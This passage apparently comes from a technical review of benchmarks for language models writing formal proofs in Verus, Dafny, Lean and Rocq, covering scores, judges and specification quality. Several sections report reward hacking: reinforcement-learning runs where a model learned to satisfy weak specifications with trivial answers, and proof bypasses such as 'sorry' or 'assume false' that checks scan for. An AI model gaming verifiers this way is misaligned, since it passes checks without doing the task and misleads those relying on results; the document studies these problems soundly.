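| Lemmas (146) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 5 | 79 | 9 | 51.5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 60 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 55.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 2 | 98 | 9 | 42.8% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 17 | 63 | 18 | 48 | 36.3% |

On invariants, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fail in different ways. Almost all of Sonnet 4.5's answers were well-formed, whether or not their meaning matched the reference. GPT-5.2 had the right meaning slightly more often, in 92 cases against 87, but 43 of those 92 answers contained errors that would have stopped Verus before it attempted a proof. GPT-5.2 therefore leads on meaning by three percentage points and Sonnet 4.5 leads on syntax by 39, so which model ranks higher depends on the weight given to each score.

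The combined score can also obscure large differences between models. GPT-5 mini's 33% on assertions is close to GPT-5.2's 34%, but it comes almost entirely from half points for answers that Verus would reject as syntactically invalid. Only four of GPT-5 mini's 146 answers were well-formed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's combined score was ten points lower than GPT-5 mini's, but it had three times as many answers that were correct in both syntax and meaning.

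Xie and Wang don't report how many of the models' answers would verify, although they had the programs and the verifier at hand. Syntactic accuracy sets an upper limit, since Verus can't verify an ill-formed file. On assertions, at most 14% of GPT-5.2's answers and 53% of Sonnet 4.5's could have verified as written. The true rates could be higher or lower than the share of answers that were correct in both syntax and meaning. An answer equivalent to the reference could still lack a detail that Z3 needs, and one of Sonnet 4.5's 58 well-formed answers on invariants that differed from the reference could still be a valid proof.

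### Removing more of the proof

Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 71.6%, when about a tenth of the blocks were missing. It scored 17.2% when all of them were missing and it had to write the whole proof. Between the same two settings, GPT-5.2's semantic accuracy fell from 73.7% to 27.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's syntactic accuracy fell from 91.6% to 45.7%.

Syntactic accuracy declined steadily as more blocks were removed, whereas semantic accuracy dropped steeply until about 40% were missing and then more slowly. Xie and Wang interpret 40% as a threshold beyond which too few steps remain for a model to work out how the proof should go. They conclude that current models "do not reason from first principles" and depend on patterns in the nearby text.

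But the curves may fall simply because each answer gets a single verdict, so an answer that must supply more blocks has more chances to fail. If GPT-5.2 had a 74% chance of getting each block right, independently of the others, it would get three blocks right 40% of the time and eight blocks right 9% of the time. The programs average almost eight blocks, since the first set has one task per block and 1,159 tasks for 150 programs. The calculated curve also falls steeply and then flattens, though the calculation assumes no threshold. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's syntax, where the chance per block is about 92%, the same calculation gives a much gentler slope and predicts 50% for eight blocks. The actual figure was 46%.

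This calculation is crude. GPT-5.2 actually scored 27% with everything missing, three times the prediction, partly because that group includes very small programs, some with only one block. Still, we would expect a large drop even if the surrounding proof gave no help. Scores for individual blocks could show whether a model gets worse at the same step when the surrounding blocks are missing.

Extra attempts helped only a little. Counting the best of ten answers raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy by 11 points on assertions, to 45%, and by three points on invariants. Sonnet 4.5 reached 47% on assertions, the highest score for that type. The ten attempts were separate, and the models saw no error messages between them. Retries with error messages helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much more on DafnyBench. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but results from ten attempts without feedback are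 weak evidence of what a model could do with it.

### Assertions and the middle of the proof

Assertions had the lowest overall accuracy for eight of the eleven configurations. Xie and Wang attribute this to reasoning, because an assertion must describe the program's exact state at one point, while an invariant or lemma can follow a more familiar pattern. But their separate scores for syntax and meaning mostly suggest that syntax is the problem. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the right meaning in 56% of the assertion tasks but wrote well-formed answers in only 4%. On invariants, the figures were 37% and 90%. Six of the eleven configurations scored higher on meaning for assertions than for invariants.

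(The paper's appendix obscures this pattern. In discussing the semantic scores for assertions, it gives 54.62% for GPT-5.2, 46.92% for Sonnet 4.5 and 28.46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those are the scores for the middle of the proof. The table for assertions has 56.16%, 39.73% and 16.44%.)

Models often left out a conversion to `int`, the same error that VCoT-Lift made in the list example. VCoT-Lift could correct it because Verus reported the problem. The models being tested received no such report, even though the benchmark's own reference proofs had passed only after repairs. In *VeruSAGE*, where Sonnet 4.5 could run Verus any number of times, it verified 81% of the tasks. Low syntactic accuracy in a single attempt is good evidence that a model has not mastered Verus, a young language with few public examples, but poor evidence about the model's logic.

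The invariants may also have been easier because most of them match hints that were already public in Verus-Bench, since lifting left them almost unchanged. The lifted assertions were new, so a model that remembered the original programs would have had an advantage on invariants but not on most assertions.

Xie and Wang have stronger evidence from the middle of the proof. All eleven configurations had lower syntactic and semantic scores on the middle third than on the first or last. Sonnet 4.5 got both syntax and meaning right on 76 of 130 tasks at the start, 37 in the middle and 70 at the end. Steps in the middle have to carry facts from one part of the program to the next, as in the link between the two loops of the list example, and Xie and Wang argue that pattern matching is of little use there. They also note that the middle steps tend to be longer, with nested function calls, whereas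 many steps at the start and end are short bounds or equalities. The benchmark doesn't separate length from logical role, so some of the drop could be due to longer answers.

Larger models didn't always do better, and thinking didn't always help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 48% overall in the middle, ahead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36%. On invariants, Qwen 3 scored 27% without thinking and 10% with it. Xie and Wang read the reasoning behind some of Qwen 3's failures and found that it often started with a sensible plan but then departed from it, sometimes calling lemmas that don't exist. In other cases it added unnecessary side conditions or slightly changed a claim. An invented lemma is an error, but an unnecessary condition may be harmless, and only running the verifier would show whether it is.

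### When a different step is still a valid step

A program usually has many valid proofs, which is a serious problem for any score based on one reference. In version (e) of the array example, for instance, a judge could fairly reject the altered invariant even though the program still verified.

VCoT-Bench is especially prone to this problem because its references contain far more than Verus needs. Every program in Verus-Bench already verified before lifting added extra steps. In the task where the whole proof of the list example is missing, a model could answer with the original hints (two sets of invariants and one assertion), and Verus would accept them. But a strict judge would probably find this answer incomplete because it lacks the 82 lifted lines, including the lemmas.

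There are also more valid alternatives when more of the proof is missing. The steps around a single missing step limit what can replace it, but when the whole proof is missing, any valid proof of the program will do, and few will resemble the reference. Semantic accuracy should therefore fall as more blocks are removed, even for a model that always finds a valid proof.

The paper's title asks whether language models can reason like automated theorem provers, and the paper concludes that they fall well short. Z3 itself was not tested because it can't write Verus assertions, and the references are language models' renderings of its proof. A low score shows that a model often doesn't reproduce these renderings in one attempt. We would also need to know that the model's different answers were wrong before concluding that it can't reason about the program.

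There are still good reasons to examine the proof itself. Xie and Wang write in their summary for lay readers that success in the final check is not enough to evaluate a model's ability. Results from VeruSAGE-Bench support this, since models there often guessed at intermediate claims and used Verus to find the useful ones. A pass rate also doesn't show where a model went wrong, while VCoT-Bench can distinguish a model that can't write Verus from one that writes it fluently but misunderstands the purpose of the step. The objection that a valid proof may differ from the reference is weakest when only a tenth of the blocks are missing, yet even then the best semantic accuracy was 74%. The judge's error rate of about 7% can't explain all of the other 26%, so the researchers would also have found that some of those answers differed from the reference.

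Xie and Wang also propose training models on the lifted proofs, showing less of each proof as the model improves and rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as a final pass. This reward would have the same problem, since a model trained to match the references could learn to avoid shorter proofs that are just as valid. Running Verus on every answer that the judge rejects would help in both training and testing, because it would separate different but working proofs from failed ones.

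### Accepted proofs in Rocq

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) examines how models' valid proofs differ from human ones in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq that works much like Lean. The team tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 187 theorems about translated Haskell library code, from a project called hs-to-coq, and 579 from Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems. Each model had one attempt at each theorem and no feedback. An answer counted if Rocq accepted it.

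OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the Haskell theorems, with 52%, when the prompt included both the earlier part of the file and the definitions from elsewhere that the original proof used. Without either, its score fell to 28%, and on Verdi it fell from 30% to 8%. The models relied on context, as they did in VCoT-Bench, but a human would also struggle to prove a theorem about definitions they hadn't seen.

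Several accepted proofs were simpler than the originals. One human proof shows that a basic type satisfies a set of algebraic laws by expanding a long list of definitions and then handling four cases separately. Both o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 settled every case with one short sequence of tactics. In Verdi, a human proved a theorem by induction in 24 lines. The o4-mini proof needed only four tactics because it used the preceding theorem in the file, which states the same fact in contrapositive form ("if not Q, then not P" instead of "if P, then Q").

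An older automated tool, CoqHammer, could also prove both of these theorems, so they don't require anything unique to language models. It failed on a third, which concerns equality of pairs. DeepSeek R1 proved that one by splitting into cases on a fact that relates two notions of equality, which gave it more information than the split in the human proof. This is a textbook technique, but it appeared with this fact only once earlier in the file. All three answers are good proofs that take a different approach from the originals, so a step-by-step comparison would make them look wrong or incomplete.

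The same study also found meaningless steps, but in proofs that failed Rocq's pass-or-fail check. On one simple theorem about lists, GPT-4o-mini made an early mistake and then repeated the same rewriting tactic, apparently without end. Bayazıt and colleagues saw this kind of repetition in both projects, though not often. A model can thus produce text in the form of a proof without making progress, which is the behaviour that worries Xie and Wang.

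An answer identical to the original proof may mean that the model memorized it, so the team looked for such matches. In the Haskell project, only short proofs matched, which could easily be coincidence. In Verdi, some longer proofs also matched, and those probably came from training data. VCoT-Bench would give full marks for such a match.

The study's one-attempt set-up already looks dated. *RAIN* (October 2026), a Rocq agent, gives the model the remaining goals and available hypotheses after each check, and collects several errors so the model can repair them together.

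### Odd theorems in Lean

VCoT-Bench's finding that a model can get the meaning right and the syntax wrong has a parallel in Lean. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested four models on "junk theorems" collected by James Hanson, which are Lean statements that sound like nonsense but compile. Many exploit the requirement that a Lean function return a value even where mathematics defines none. For example, Lean can return 0 as the first element of an empty list of numbers, and one can then prove this as a theorem.

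The researchers asked each model whether a piece of code compiles and, in a separate conversation, what it means. The models couldn't run Lean. People graded the explanations from 0 to 2, based on whether the model had recognized the trick.

| Model | Explanation (0 to 2) | Correct about compiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.91 | 4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.51 | 4% |
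| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 18% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro could explain nearly every trick, yet it predicted that 96% of the examples would fail to compile. Yuan and colleagues conclude that understanding such a theorem and knowing whether Lean will accept it are separate skills. The explanations are evidence of understanding, but the compilation scores are harder to interpret because every example compiles. A model with no knowledge of Lean could score 100% by always answering "yes", or close to zero by rejecting anything that looks absurd. Adding similar code that doesn't compile would show whether the models can tell the two apart.

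The same gap appears on ordinary mathematics in the main part of MathAdv, which contains 321 university-level problems, most with a formal statement in Lean. GPT-5.4 proved about 11% in Lean. But it picked the most useful theorem or strategy from a list for 83% of the problems that had such a question, and it found the right answer to 64% of the 81 problems recast as calculations. These questions are easier than writing a full proof and cover different subsets, so the difference in scores doesn't measure syntax alone. Still, the scores suggest that a model often has some relevant knowledge even when its Lean proof fails.

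Success could also depend on wording. Experts rewrote 30 of the problems so that they looked different but required the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean proofs, solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. Most of the other models also lost more problems than they gained, though only by a few. This kind of test avoids the problem with reference proofs because Lean accepts any valid proof of each version.

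Yuan and colleagues also returned Lean's error messages to two models for up to three rounds, while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. Both models improved, mainly because they could correct local errors in syntax and types. Many proofs then failed for other reasons, such as goals left unproved or theorems applied in the wrong place. Of the 66 assertion answers that GPT-5.2 got right only in meaning, some may likewise need just one added `as int` to work, while others may have further errors that Verus would not report until the file was well-formed.

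## The vericoding benchmark: code and proof from a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues give a model a formal specification and ask it to write both the program and its proof. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes unverified code from an informal description. The task is larger than restoring missing hints or proof steps in a program that somebody else wrote. It also lets the model choose an algorithm that is easy to prove, and switch to another if the proof fails.

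In one task, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers and prove it correct. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first, so [0, 1, 1] stands for 6. The specification defines a list's value with the function `str2int`, and the result must be a valid list for which `str2int(result) == str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)`. The task file has holes for the program, the proof and any helper functions or lemmas, but it doesn't include a method for carrying digits.

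### Where the specifications came from

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from verification benchmarks such as DafnyBench, which already had formal specifications, so the team only had to delete the code and proofs. Others came from Python problem collections and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library, which first had to be converted automatically into formal specifications. The team also wrote simplified Dafny versions of 13 functions for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography relies on, and turned them into 62 "BigNum" tasks by supplying different combinations of helper functions. More than half of the Lean specifications come from FVAPPS, a set of Lean versions of Python problems.

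Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to translate many of the specifications so that the benchmark would cover the same problems in several languages. The model revised each translation using the verifier's error messages until it compiled. An LLM judge then compared the translation with the original to check for lost conditions, such as a postcondition replaced by `true`. Compilation, formatting and quality checks left 10,868 tasks, with 2,334 in Dafny, 2,166 in Verus and 6,368 in Lean. According to the project's README, the researchers keep specifications that don't compile in a separate folder for others to repair.

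Some poor translations remain in the benchmark. One Dafny specification describes a grid that the program reads from text, and relies on text-splitting functions that have no body. In the Verus version, the translating model made these functions return the word "dummy" and reduced the condition for valid input to `true`. The file compiles, but its precondition no longer places any requirement on the grid.

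### Five attempts and a search for bypasses

Models get five attempts at each task, or ten for BigNum, and receive the errors from each failed attempt before the next one. A model returns one block of text per hole, and a script inserts the blocks into the original file, so the model cannot edit the specification, which it could do in DafnyBench. In Lean, the search for bypasses rejects `sorry`, `admit`, new axioms, `unsafe` code and an attribute that hands a function over to outside code. The Lean prompt still permits `sorry` in early attempts so that a model can check whether the rest of a proof works before filling the gap.

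A search for suspicious words could miss some tricks. For example, a model could open a comment in one block and close it in a later one, commenting out the part of the specification between them. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this but found no case of it. When they read a sample of accepted answers, they found no cheating that the script had missed.

### Scores in three languages

The team tested nine models from 2025. The table's percentages by source count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

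| Source | Origin | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Python competition problems | 83% | 39% | 39% |
| NumPyTriple | NumPy documentation | 78% | 56% | 8% |
| DafnyBench | Dafny programs | 72% | 35% | 34% |
| VerifiedCogen | Verus programs | 96% | 78% | 44% |
| Verina | Lean tasks | 87% | 47% | 25% |
| HumanEval | Python exercises | 93% | 26% | 8% |
| BigNum | New Dafny specifications | 48% | 5% | 13% |
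| NumPySimple | NumPy documentation | 76% | 38% | 53% |
| **All, combined** | | **82%** | **44%** | **27%** |
| **Best single model** | | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The combined scores reflect up to 45 attempts on most tasks, so the best single model's score in each language better indicates what a user could have expected. The Lean figures exclude FVAPPS because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. The nine models together solved 42% of the 4,006 FVAPPS tasks, and including those tasks would have raised the combined Lean score to about 36%.

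Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a plain-English description to the prompt did not raise the combined score on the Verina tasks. The score fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. A full specification already determines the answer, so a description may add little. With a weak specification, a description could even lower the score, because a program that solves the described problem is harder to verify than one that returns the simplest value the specification allows. The experiment measured only whether answers verified, so the descriptions may still have brought some programs closer to what the problem asked for.

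The bottom rows depend partly on the mix of sources, so they don't reliably rank the languages. Dafny leads in every source, and part of that lead is probably real, because its solver finds many proof steps unaided and its integers are unbounded. Models score higher in Lean than in Verus on BigNum and NumPySimple, and almost the same in both on APPS and DafnyBench. Much of the overall gap between Verus and Lean comes from NumPyTriple, whose Lean tasks use a new feature for reasoning about programs that the models had probably seen little of in training. Without that source, Verus's lead shrinks from about 17 points to about 7.

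The tasks also differ between languages. The Lean versions of HumanEval come from a separate benchmark, CLEVER, with its own specifications. Even a close translation can change what a model has to do. In the binary addition task, the program can't call `str2int` in Dafny or Verus, where it exists only for verification, but it can in Lean, where `str2int` is an ordinary function. A Lean program can therefore convert both lists to numbers, use built-in addition and convert the sum back, which avoids the digit-by-digit algorithm. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) shows Claude Opus 4.7 taking this approach in an attempt at a related task. Zhao and colleagues considered scores on such different tasks not directly comparable, so they built AlgoVeri, which has identical requirements in all three languages.

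### Results with 2026 models

Yao repeated part of the Lean test with newer models, using the 423 tasks from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and Verina. With the original five-attempt loop and reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. The 2025 paper doesn't state its reasoning settings, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

Yao got a much bigger gain from a different loop, which let the models reason before answering, kept the whole conversation from one round to the next, and gave them a search tool for mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. GPT-5.4 then solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0% within 50 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 38.1%. More feedback from Lean can't explain the gain at ten calls, because GPT-5.4 submitted code only about 3.5 times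 on average and spent most of its calls searching for lemmas. Yao made the three changes together, so their separate effects are unknown.

On BigNum, GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of the 62 tasks after ten calls and 20 after 20 calls, then solved another 22 in the next ten. It finished with 54. Yao suggests that a model may keep using its first approach for many rounds before trying a better one. A limit of five or ten attempts would have missed most of the tasks GPT-5.4 eventually solved.

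Yao concludes that the benchmark is effectively saturated, though the 95% covers only the three sources that Yao judged high quality. Yao excluded the other sources because their specifications were converted automatically from documentation or Python code, or came partly from GitHub. Even so, 234 of the 423 specifications are machine translations into Lean. The benchmark's quality check also found definitions left as `sorry` in the fixed part of 49 of the 62 Lean BigNum files, so a proof in one of those files is complete only relative to the missing definitions.

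### Accepted answers to the wrong specification

Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of accepted answers, five from each source in each language. About 9% of them satisfied specifications that were too weak, and another 15% satisfied poor translations. They point out that these are still valid vericoding tasks, though different from the intended ones.

In one Lean task from CLEVER, the program should sort a list and remove duplicates, so that [5, 3, 5, 2] becomes [2, 3, 5]. The specification requires the result to be sorted and adds this condition for every number `x`:

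```lean
x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1
```

Here `l` is the input, and the condition means that `x` is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model returned the empty list for every input. This satisfies the condition because `x` is never in the result and never occurs once in it, so both sides are false. The specification accepts any sorted selection of distinct numbers from the input, including [3] or [2, 5], because it doesn't require any number from the input to appear. The condition should have required each number to occur once in the result if it is in the input and not at all otherwise. The task file contains an example with the right output, and running the model's code on it would have shown that the empty list was wrong.

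The Lean specification for one NumPy task leaves out even more. The task is to compute the convolution of two lists, which combines them through sums of products, but the specification fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would pass.

If 24% of all successes had such problems, the combined scores for solving the intended task would be about 62% in Dafny, 34% in Verus and 20% in Lean. These figures are rough because the sample had at most 125 answers and gave a source with 62 tasks the same weight as one with 600. The problems were also unevenly spread. Many of the Verus specifications had become weak in translation, and some of the Lean ones had been weak from the start. The team reports no issues in Dafny apart from redundant lemmas, but it also mentions that models gave trivial solutions where the specification was weak. The Verus score therefore probably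 needs the largest correction, and the Dafny score may need a larger one than the reported issues suggest.

Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are also likely to be more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. This bias becomes much more serious when developers train a model on the benchmark.

### The verifier's verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier seems ideal for scoring because it is automatic and hard to exploit. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) tried this approach with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the benchmark's Dafny versions of APPS problems.

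An answer earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Answers that changed a precondition or postcondition, or that used bypasses such as `assume false`, also earned 0. The model wrote eight answers to each task, and training compared each answer's reward *r* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the eight:

advantage = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose seven of eight answers attempt the real problem and compile but fail to verify, while the eighth exploits a weak specification and verifies. The eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each, so the model becomes more likely to exploit the specification and less likely to attempt the real problem.

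The average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Compiling alone earned 0.1, so between 53% and 58% of the answers verified at the peak. The training software recorded the answers to five of these tasks throughout the run. But Tan found that these answers had become short and repetitive, and that many exploited flaws in the specifications.

One flaw was a postcondition too weak to define the task. A problem called Cowbell Packing takes two integers and a list, and its specification requires only `result >= 0`. The model's solution was `result := 0`, which Dafny verifies for every valid input even though the program ignores that input.

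Another problem, Farm-area, has a specification that contains the solution. Its helper function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, computes `a * b - a - b + 1`, and the postcondition requires the result to equal that function's value. The model just called the function. Unlike the constant 0, this gives the right number as long as the helper is right, so a user might be happy with the program. But the problem doesn't test whether the model can work out the area, because the specification already includes the formula.

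Dafny correctly accepted both answers. They would also pass Tan's stricter measure of success, which additionally requires an unchanged specification and no bypasses, because that measure detects cheating by the model and the fault here was in the task.

Leaks are difficult to prevent. Bursuc and colleagues make some helper functions "ghost", so they exist only for verification and the program can't call them, but in Farm-area a model could still copy the formula. When a problem's whole answer is one formula, a specification precise enough to rule out wrong answers will almost inevitably reveal the right one. Finding the largest element of an array is different, because the specification can describe the answer without giving a way to find it.

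The training data may have been worse than the published benchmark. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. The total, 883, matches the number of Dafny specifications generated from APPS before the benchmark's checks cut them to 677, so the run probably included tasks that the checks had rejected. The thesis gives no estimate of how much of the 0.581 came from exploits, and five tasks are too few to tell.

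### Training on filtered tasks

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the benchmark's checks. The model rated how faithful each specification was to the intended task, how much of the solution the specification revealed and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 tasks met the thresholds, including 196 of the 677 from APPS. The other half are not all faulty, because the filter also removes tasks that are too easy and relies on a model's judgement. Still, the result suggests that weaknesses are far more common among the Dafny tasks than the inspection of accepted answers found.

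On the filtered tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These tasks were harder and came from more sources, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure exploitation alone.

Tan also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which could make up to four attempts with Dafny's error messages. Its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. The thesis summarizes this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward with a single attempt, so the larger model's initial 5.4% is a fairer baseline.

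The larger model hardly learned to repair its mistakes. In the recorded validation runs, it verified 87 tasks on the first attempt and only three after a failure. In the training runs, its answers later became empty or nearly empty in about half of the sequences that began with a failure.

One of the rare repairs was on a task much like the array example, finding the largest element. The loop invariant in the first attempt was too weak to prove the postcondition. Dafny accepted the fourth attempt, in which the model wrote that the current maximum occurs in the part of the array already visited and is at least as large as everything there. The invariants of version (e) express the same facts.

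## AlgoVeri: the same algorithms in three languages

The vericoding benchmark's scores can't show how much of Dafny's lead comes from the language itself. Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to compare the languages. It has 77 textbook algorithms, each with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. A model receives the specification and a description of the algorithm, writes both the program and its proof, and has up to 15 rounds to repair them.

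The algorithms include sorting methods, heaps, shortest paths in graphs and Gaussian elimination. Many are hard to verify because their correctness depends on a property of a whole data structure. For example, a red-black tree is a search tree whose nodes are coloured red or black to keep it balanced. Every path from the root to a leaf must contain the same number of black nodes. Inserting a value can take several small rearrangements. Proving that one rearrangement keeps the values in order is fairly easy, but the full proof must show that all paths still have the same number of black nodes once the insertion is complete.

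### Specifications with the same meaning

Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications by hand and reviewed them. One task asks for the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the answer is 3 (the numbers 3, 4 and 5). In all three languages, the specification requires that some increasing subsequence have the returned length and that none be longer. The vericoding benchmark contains the same problem, but its Dafny and Verus versions only require a result between 0 and the length of the list. The placeholder body in the Dafny file, `result := 0`, already satisfies this. The benchmark's Lean version requires the true maximum, so the Lean task is far harder.

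AlgoVeri's specification also doesn't show how to compute the answer. The usual program works through the list and computes each new length from earlier ones. A specification could have defined the right length by the same recurrence, but Zhao and colleagues avoided such recursive definitions. The model therefore has to find the recurrence itself and prove that it gives the length of the longest subsequence.

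Specifications with the same meaning can still require different amounts of work. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs are unidiomatic in Lean. The languages also handle numbers differently. In the maximum-flow task, the program computes how much can flow from one point of a network to another when each connection has a limited capacity. The specification allows at most 1,000 nodes and capacities up to 100,000 in all three languages, but only Verus proofs need these limits, because they must show that no sum overflows Verus's fixed-width integers.

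For some of the hardest tasks, the team also tested the specifications in Lean. They split each specification into clauses and proved that every clause is satisfiable and that dropping any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. For instance, if a sorting specification didn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, a program could return any sorted list.

These tests can find contradictory or superfluous clauses, but not missing ones. Version (d) of the array example would pass both tests because its only postcondition, that the result occurs in the array, can be satisfied, and without it any integer would be accepted. Testing clauses one at a time can also miss conflicts between them, since `result > 5` and `result < 3` are each satisfiable alone. A complete proof of a program would rule out such a conflict, but for many of the hardest tasks, no model produced one. The specifications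 therefore depend mainly on the experts' review.

### Accepted programs and requested algorithms

AlgoVeri has two scores. The first, which Zhao and colleagues call "compiler verified", requires only that the verifier report no errors, so an answer with a bypass can count. For the second, an LLM judge reads each accepted answer and decides whether it properly implements the algorithm in the description.

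The table gives the number of tasks, out of 77, that each model passed before and after the judge's check. GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026, had one run of up to eight rounds, and Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, had one run of up to 15. The other four are open-weight models from the second half of 2025. Each had ten runs of up to 15 rounds, and a task counts if any run succeeded.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
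|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 38 → 33 | 11 → 9 | 18 → 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 → 22 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 → 23 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27 → 26 | 9 → 8 | 4 → 4 |
| Devstral 2 | 26 → 14 | 11 → 10 | 5 → 5 |

Every model did best in Dafny. The order of the other two languages depends on the model, though Zhao and colleagues rank Verus second and Lean last. Verifiers accepted more answers in Lean than in Verus from both GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-OSS-120B still did better in Lean than in Verus after the judge's check.

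Some of the answers the judge removed contained a bypass, like version (c) of the array example, and so proved nothing about the program.

Other answers had sound proofs of a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Zhao and colleagues give the example of union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points to another item in its group, and following the pointers leads to one item that represents the whole group. Path compression points the items along the way directly to that representative, which makes later searches faster without changing their results. A model can therefore leave out path compression and still prove that its program meets the specification.

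AlgoVeri labels both kinds of failure "semantic". The label fits the union-find program if "semantic" covers everything in the request, because the description asked for path compression and the program lacks it. But missing an instruction isn't evidence of faulty reasoning about the program the model wrote. The failure is also partly due to a gap in the specification, which could require every item on the searched route to point at the representative afterwards. The model would then have to prove this property, and a judge wouldn't need to check for it. A specification would have to count steps, though, to distinguish bubble sort from merge sort.

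A simpler algorithm isn't always worse, and a different one may be better. One of the paper's examples is a linear search through a sorted list. Binary search would satisfy the same specification in far fewer steps, but a judge following its instructions should reject it.

The judge's instructions also rule out a third kind of answer, which calls a ready-made library function. The judge answers only yes or no, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many rejections had each cause. The nine Lean answers from GPT-5.3 Codex that the judge rejected could all contain `sorry`, or all be sound proofs about programs that take a shortcut. A text search for bypasses, like the one in the vericoding benchmark, would have told most of these cases apart. In Lean, the search would need to ignore the `sorry` placeholders that some AlgoVeri files already contain in place of proofs that helper definitions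 terminate.

### How far to trust the judge

Zhao and colleagues don't name the judge model or compare its verdicts with human ones. They tell the judge that each answer is the work of a student who may be trying to cheat, which could make the judge too strict. It could also miss a well-hidden bypass.

Xie and Wang did test their judge for VCoT-Bench, and its verdicts differed from theirs about 7% of the time. If AlgoVeri's judge wrongly rejected 7% of good answers, it would remove about three of Gemini 3 Flash's 43 accepted answers in Dafny and one of its 20 in Verus. Most of the 12 rejections in Dafny would then be correct, but the single rejection in Verus could easily be a mistake.

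Running the programs gives evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified programs on competition tests, and 32 of the 75 programs for easy problems passed, but only 6 of the 52 for medium problems did. Some of the programs that ran out of time or memory used slow algorithms that were easier to verify. Others may have been slow because the team compiled them to Python, where Dafny's sets and maps run inefficiently. A time limit can therefore reject a program that uses the right algorithm, and it can't distinguish two algorithms of similar speed. But a feature such as path compression is requested for its speed, which a test on large inputs measures directly.

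### Different errors in each language

Zhao and colleagues also classified Gemini 3 Flash's errors after each repair round. They counted an answer with a syntax or type error in that category even if its proof was also wrong.

In Dafny, most syntax and type errors disappeared within the first few rounds. After that, the model mainly had to correct invariants and assertions that Dafny couldn't prove. In Verus, where code must follow both Rust's rules and Verus's own, syntax and type errors remained common through all 15 rounds.

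In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that don't exist, and when it did find real ones, it often failed to build a proof from them. The analysis puts type mismatches in a separate category for Dafny and Verus, but counts them as failed proofs in Lean because a Lean proof is itself an expression with a type. Lean's failed proofs may therefore include some errors that have little to do with logic.

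Using the same algorithms in each language helps to separate knowledge of an algorithm from knowledge of a language. Gemini 3 Flash passed both the verifier and the judge on 31 tasks in Dafny and 19 in Verus, so it succeeded in Dafny but failed in Verus on at least 12 algorithms. If the judge was right about those Dafny answers, the model had found working code and the invariants to prove it, so it probably failed in Verus because of syntax, type conversions, overflow or the hints that the solver needed.

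The gap between Dafny and Lean is harder to interpret. At least 25 algorithms passed in Dafny but not in Lean, where the model has to supply many steps that Z3 finds automatically in Dafny. The model may produce the right invariant but fail to write out the full proof for it.

Zhao and colleagues write that AlgoVeri's pass rates measure a model's ability to reason mathematically. That is reasonable for the later rounds in Dafny, but their error analysis makes it doubtful for Verus, where many answers failed before the proof stage. VCoT-Bench's low syntax scores for assertions were a sign of the same problem.

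Some low scores are better evidence that the model lacked the ideas needed for a proof. On graph algorithms with the most complex invariants, success was close to zero in all three languages. Syntax can't explain this in Dafny, where the model usually fixed its syntax errors within a few rounds.

### A pilot study in Coq

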